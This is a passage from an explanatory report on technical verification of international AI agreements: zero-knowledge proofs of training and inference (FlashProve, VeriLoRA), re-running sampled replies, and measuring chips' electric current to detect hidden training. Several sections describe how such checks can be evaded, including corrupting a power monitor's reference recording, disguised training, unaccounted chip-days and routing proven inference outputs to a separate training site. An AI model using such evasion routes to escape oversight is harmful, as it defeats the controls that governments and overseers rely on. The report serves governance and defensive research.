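Verde also requires exactly reproducible arithmetic, which so far works only for jobs that fit on one chip and use 32-bit numbers. Developers commonly use lower-precision numbers to save memory and time, and they spread large jobs over many chips. Arun and colleagues leave support for multi-chip jobs to future work.

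Today's ledgers also can't act as the referee. Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the kind of numbers AI uses, and Allen and colleagues consider Verde not directly suitable for smart contracts because the referee may have to multiply very large tables of numbers. For now, a contract could hold the deposits and hashes, but the countries would need a separate computer they both trusted to act as the referee.

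Allen and colleagues also describe the game of coding, which tolerates small differences between results. A smart contract collects results from several parties and pays only for those that are close to one another. Researchers have used this to check the training of small models. But two models with nearly the same weights can behave differently, so they warn that a cheat might look for a harmful model within the permitted margin. The method also rewards agreement, as the simplest oracle networks do.

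### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a second trainer and keep the data secret. Producing one takes even more work for training than for inference, because the proof has to cover every calculation in every training step, including how much to change each weight.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the overhead of earlier systems, including zkPoT, ZKAudit and Kaizen. *zkDL* (2023) describes a fast system for a small network, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports a proof of training for what seems to be the largest model so far. In most systems, the developer must first commit to the hidden numbers, which takes extra time.

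| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Training a very simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 5 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 15 minutes, plus 4 for commitments |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under a second |
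| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 4 minutes, plus 9 for commitments |

Kaizen and zkDL tested networks of about the same size, but their proving times differ by a factor of almost a thousand. Because the networks and methods were different, neither time reliably predicts how long proofs for another model would take. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 78,000 steps, the length of the 2021 experiments, would take more than two years.

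VeriLoRA's experiment used a model with 13 billion weights, which is much closer to the size of a modern language model. But the system proves a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The experiment covered a single step on a single piece of text. At about four minutes each, proofs for 10,000 pieces of text would take about 29 days on the same chip, not counting the commitments. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

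If the cryptography in these systems is sound, a developer has a negligible chance of passing off a false calculation as a true one, so the systems don't have error rates in the way SciCheck does. The experiments therefore measured the resources the proofs require instead of simulating cheating. But the guarantee covers only the arithmetic. A proof that a developer trained on hidden data doesn't show whether an agreement allowed that data, unless the proof includes a separate test for that.

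Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scored on them. The developer can't tune the model to the texts because they are chosen after the commitment. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues got these times by measuring the separate operations on artificial data and adding them up, so a complete proof might take longer.

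Like attestation, this kind of proof suits an agreement that requires safety tests before release better than one that limits training, because it contains no information about how the developer made the model or how much computing that took.

The December reports of a weakness in elliptic curves affect these proofs too. VeriLoRA and the system by Liang and colleagues both use elliptic curves for their commitments, so a government that could break those curves might commit to one model and then prove things about another. Verde's checkpoints use hashes instead.

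### How far this is from a frontier run

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each example. By that rule, training the largest simple network in SciCheck's tests took about 10¹³ operations. Training runs for frontier models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, a trillion times as many.

The number of chips may be a bigger problem than the number of operations, since Verde's software gives exactly repeatable results on only one chip at a time. When thousands of chips train a model together, they combine their partial results over a network, and the rounding changes with the order in which they are combined. Exactly repeatable training would require keeping that order the same in every run without slowing the cluster too much. Nobody appears to have shown that this works for a frontier run.

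If it did work, spot-checks might be practical. Suppose a model with a trillion weights were trained on 10,000 chips for 100 days. At four bytes per weight, plus eight for the records that the training method keeps, each checkpoint would be 12 terabytes. The verifier would need about 150 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load one. If those chips ran as efficiently as the original ones, they could repeat a thousandth of the training in about a week. That would be a large but plausible job for a cluster that two governments guard together.

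Verde and the method of Srivastava and colleagues both require a second trainer to repeat the full training run. That trainer would need its own frontier data centre and would end up with a copy of the model, which might be what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### Why one valid proof is not enough

Even if all these problems were solved and Country A gave Country B a perfect proof of how it trained a permitted model, B still wouldn't know what else A's chips had done.

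In the earlier example, A's site had 10,000 chips, and so 310,000 chip-days available over the 31 days of March. If A proves runs that used 200,000 of them, every proof could be valid and 110,000 chip-days would still be unaccounted for. By MIRI's estimates, 1,000 H100s reach the banned threshold in about 12 days, so the missing time would be enough for about nine runs of that size.

Comparing the proven work with the site's total capacity would narrow the gap, but proofs of training don't show how long the calculations took. A might train the permitted model efficiently in 150,000 chip-days, claim that it took 200,000, and use the other 50,000 for something else. To detect this, B needs to know how fast the job could have run on that equipment. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed, and the power use that should go with it, among the unsolved research problems.

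The proof also covers training only up to the last checkpoint. A can continue training the model afterward, and B will notice only if it sees the later version or a record of the chips that made it. A would not hand over logs from undeclared chips at another site either.

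## Experiments in checking what chips and deployed models are doing

Many rules about AI apply after training ends. A country may promise to serve only models that have passed a safety test, or to use certain chips only for serving customers. Researchers published experiments on verifying both promises in November 2026. Work on the first promise produced a cryptographic proof, and work on the second produced a sensor signal. A rival government could check either one itself, which leaves less for staked reporters to do.

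### Proving which model wrote a reply

If you send a question to a chatbot, you can't tell which model answered. The provider may have passed your question to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server may have altered the reply. Safety testers have a similar problem, because a company could show them one model and serve another to users.

On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets the recipient check. It uses a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that takes far less work to check than to make. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. The procedure has four steps:

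1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a file of 6.5 megabytes.
2. The provider's model answers a request.
3. The provider makes a proof that the committed weights produce that reply to that request.
4. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment, on an ordinary processor and without seeing the weights.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active at any moment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs. (A token here is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.)

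| Task | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | The provider, once per 16 million requests or so | 39 minutes |
| Proving a request of 1,024 tokens | The provider | About 9 seconds on one H100, at 110 tokens a second |
| Storing and sending that proof | The provider | 19 megabytes |
| Checking it | Anyone | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

This is much faster than earlier work. The only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) presented a method as an advance because it was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof for a model with 7 billion weights, though it offered weaker guarantees. Allen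 and colleagues judged that proofs for frontier language models were several orders of magnitude out of reach. FlashProve makes that judgement out of date, at least for inference on a model of Maverick's size.

Generating a proof for a reply still takes far more computation than generating the reply. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load. With an overhead of 70 to 95 times, Country A would need 700,000 to 950,000 additional chips to prove all of its 10,000 chips' March output by the end of that month.

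A could prove only a sample of its replies. It would first commit to a list of all of them, and B would then pick some at random for A to prove. By the same arithmetic as for spot-checks of training, 300 proofs would give B a 95% chance of catching A if 1% of the listed replies came from another model. One H100 could make those proofs in about 47 minutes if each request had 1,024 tokens. Proofs may also get faster, since *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a substantial body of work on speeding them up with specialised hardware. However, this check would not cover replies that A left off the list.

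### Whether to trust the proof

Anthropic's AI, Claude, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The guarantees are that an honest provider can produce a valid proof, that a dishonest one has a negligible chance of passing off a false reply, and that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

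FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs, a fast one for daily use and a slow reference version in Lean. They agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec says the system has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) and the team does not promise that they match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified. If the checker is sound, a bug in that program should not let a false reply through, but it might leak something about the weights, which would worry Country A more than Country B.

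Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while customers use a version that calculates with rounded decimals. The two versions can diverge in long replies, or when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. When they do, an honest provider can't produce a proof. Under an AI agreement, the missing proof would look like a violation, and a reporter could mistakenly report it as one in good faith.

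Song, an independent researcher, designed a rival system that works with the decimals and checks random parts of each calculation. In its default setting, it can accept a reply when just under half of the calculation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song's main test used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves the exact output of its own serving software, but the system's zero-knowledge mode does not exist yet.

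Staked reporters add little to a working proof. Country B or any third country can check the proof in 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so it has no reason to pay a reporter to do it. Slashing would be fairer here than in almost any other part of an AI agreement, because anyone with the file could repeat the check and expose a false report. A shared ledger would be more useful, since a dated copy of the commitment would stop Country A from quietly replacing it.

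The proof also doesn't show which chips did the work. Song says explicitly that a provider using *FlashProve-Next* proves that it holds a valid calculation, regardless of where it ran. So B could confirm that A's replies came from the approved model without learning what A's site computed in March.

### Re-running a sample of replies

The method that needs less computation is to re-run some requests and compare the new replies with the originals. The verifier needs the model's weights, the full input for each request, and the random seed (the number that determines the random sampling). Re-running a reply takes about as much computation as generating it, so a verifier could re-run 70 to 95 replies with the computation needed for one FlashProve proof.

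Rounding differences between chips make an exact match unreliable, as in training. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the provider save a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it runs. The fingerprint tolerates small differences but changes if someone has modified the model. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, with LambdaClass, have since designed CommitLLM for models with public weights. The provider serves customers on its normal chips, commits to what it did, and answers audits later. The researchers present this as a compromise between fingerprints, which a provider can fool, and full proofs, which require too much computation for everyday use.

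The drawback is that re-running a reply requires the model's weights, which, as Song points out, customers don't have when a company keeps them private. Country A would have to put its model and samples of its users' prompts where Country B's software could use them. That could be the small cluster, guarded by both countries, that Baker and colleagues suggested for other tests.

Deposits have a clearer purpose here, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison and have to rely on whoever ran it. Song cites existing "proof-of-sampling" schemes that use staked verifiers, each of whom holds the model. For a treaty, though, every extra verifier is another place from which the weights could leak, whereas a cluster under joint guard needs only one copy.

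### What the identity of a model leaves open

Both methods suit a rule that a company may serve only the model that passed a safety test. The tester still has to check that the published commitment matches the model it tested. This is easy if the weights are public, because anyone can recompute the commitment. If the weights are private, the tester or a cluster it trusts would need access to them.

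Other rules about deployment depend on facts outside the weights. A company can give a model hidden instructions before each conversation, screen requests with a second AI system, or refuse certain customers. A proof covers only the calculation its designers specified.

| Rule | Would a proof of inference settle it? |
|---|---|
| Serve only the model that passed the test | Yes, for the replies it covers, if the commitment is the right one |
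| Keep the approved hidden instructions | Only if the commitment includes them, as it does in *FlashProve-Next* |
| Screen every request for dangerous content | Not by itself. Song notes that a separate screening model would need its own commitment |
| Refuse service to certain people or organisations | No. The proof does not establish who typed the request |
| Don't use the model to plan attacks | No. The same answer can serve a student or a soldier |

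The understanding between Trump and Xi about military AI belongs with the last two rows. A proof could show that a particular model recommended a target, but not whether a human then made the decision. Staked reporters would need to see inside the command post to report on that, and putting down a deposit wouldn't give them access.

### Measuring a chip's electric current

Even if every reply to a customer is genuine, the same chips may train a forbidden model between requests. Country B could try to detect this from the chips' power use, which follows different patterns for different kinds of work. Calculation speed limits how fast a chip reads a prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it writes a reply. Training produces another pattern because the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights.

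Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 17 AI models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier was 97% accurate on model families that were not in its training data. It detected only 48% to 88% of cases of one type of disguised training, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98%.

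That approach requires the verifier to guess how a cheat might disguise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) asked whether the chip was doing anything other than its declared work, rather than whether it was training.

Kimpson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The method works as follows:

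1. A program learns what permitted work looks like, from recordings of the chip sitting idle, reading prompts and writing replies. It never sees an example of training.
2. It cuts new recordings into five-second windows and scores how unusual each window is, using 25 measurements of the current's rhythm.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold, at a level that about 5% of their windows exceed.
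4. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows cross the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five evasion strategies that Kimpson tested. On the main test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and for the other 141 the median delay was 3.0 seconds. A delay of seconds would be more than fast enough for MIRI's draft treaty, under which a hidden run might need days to cross the limit.

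There was one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and it came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip spent less than half an hour on inference (writing replies), so Kimpson calculates that the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

Even the idle rate of false alarms would be a problem at scale. If each of Country A's 10,000 chips raised one about every eight hours, inspectors would have about 1,200 to investigate every hour. Inspectors could limit their response to times when many chips raised alarms at once, as they presumably would during a large training run, but Kimpson had only one chip and could not test this.

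An alarm also doesn't prove that the chip is training a model. When the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A smart contract that took A's deposit at the first alarm would penalize A without that investigation.

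### When the monitor stays quiet

The weak point is the reference, the recording of permitted work used to train the monitor and set its threshold. The verifier has to make this recording on the operator's own chip while the operator controls the software, so Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong.

Some mistakes are obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would see that the system wasn't working and know to record the missing work.

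Other failures are invisible. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal or set its threshold too high. It then misses hidden training but raises no alarm during permitted work, as a working monitor would. In one test, Kimpson caused the same effect by mistake, using idle time to help set the threshold but leaving it out of the data the program learned from. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

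Kimpson suggests that the verifier regularly run some known training to check that the monitor flags it. In the experiment, the working monitor flagged all of this training, while the monitor that had missed every episode flagged 0.17%. But a damaged monitor could still pass this test, because it may notice ordinary training and miss something subtler. The known training has to resemble whatever a cheat would hide, and the verifier still has to guess what that would be. Kimpson also advises having someone witness the recording of the references and spreading it over several days. A monitor using references from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the reply-writing on other days.

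The experiment also used a small AI model, with 168 million weights, over 2,000 times fewer than the one FlashProve handled. Real data centres serve many models to changing numbers of customers, and the reference would have to include all that work. The evasion strategies did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government's engineers would adapt theirs. Kimpson also assumed that the operator could not touch the sensor. Ensuring this in Country A's building would require seals, cameras or guards.

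Power measurements may work better when combined with other evidence. Kimpson mentions a separate study, with Mauricio Baker and another colleague, that found a much lower limit on how much computing a site could hide when the verifier could re-run the declared work. This is relevant to the chip-days that proofs of training leave unexplained.

If Country B trusts the sensor, it can take the signal directly and doesn't need reporters to pass it on. If the reference is corrupt, deposits don't help either. Ten honest reporters would truthfully report that the monitor raised no alarm and collect their fees, and their deposits couldn't be slashed because they hadn't lied. B would gain more from having one trusted inspector present when the reference is recorded, though a ledger could usefully hold a hash of the reference so that nobody could replace it later without being noticed.

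### Checking inference first

These experiments matter to a dispute about what researchers should build next. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes two options. Under inference-only verification, countries pause training, and the verifier checks that known chips only run permitted models. Under training verification, some training continues, and the verifier checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui sees growing interest in putting inference first. The AI 2040 plan, for example, proposes verifying inference before verifying training.

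There are good technical reasons for this order. FlashProve can prove a whole reply from a model with 400 billion weights in seconds, while the largest proof of training so far covers a single step of a limited kind of fine-tuning. A pause on all training is also easier to check with sensors, because the verifier only needs a list of permitted work and can investigate everything else, which is how Kimpson's monitor works. If some training is legal, the verifier has to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, and no one has shown that a current sensor can do that.

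David (in Somerville) (2026), a forum writer who disclaims any expertise, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the verification tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers, which would make a pause cheaper and, in the writer's view, more likely.

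Some measures aim to prevent training on chips that serve customers, rather than detect it. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes wiping the machines' memory every few minutes, so that a half-trained model would be erased, and re-running outputs to limit hidden messages to less than 0.01% of the capacity. The post's guess is that any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and that finding a workaround would take at least a year. But this guess excludes rapid research by AI itself, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

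Lui cautions against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference, but doesn't call that work useless. This seems right, because tools that can only check inference can only support a complete halt to training. Governments that would accept a limit on training but not a ban would have no way to verify the limit. Even MIRI's draft, one of the strictest proposals, allows small training runs, and larger ones with approval. A pause also has to end at some point, and if nobody has worked on checking training by then, countries will have to choose between extending the pause and trusting each other.

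These plans also depend on a clearer line between inference and training than exists. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that improves a model's answers to outside users from inference that a lab runs as part of a larger training programme. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that a model learns from are generated by inference. One site could produce them with an approved model and attach a valid proof to each without being flagged, and a second site could use them to train a successor.

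So the verifier also has to know where the replies go. Re-running outputs and restricting the network may stop a site from secretly sending data out, but a reply that leaves openly could be going to a customer or to a training programme. Proofs and current sensors can't show what the replies are for, so reporters would have to decide, much as an auditor does when sorting a company's jobs into "capabilities" and everything else.
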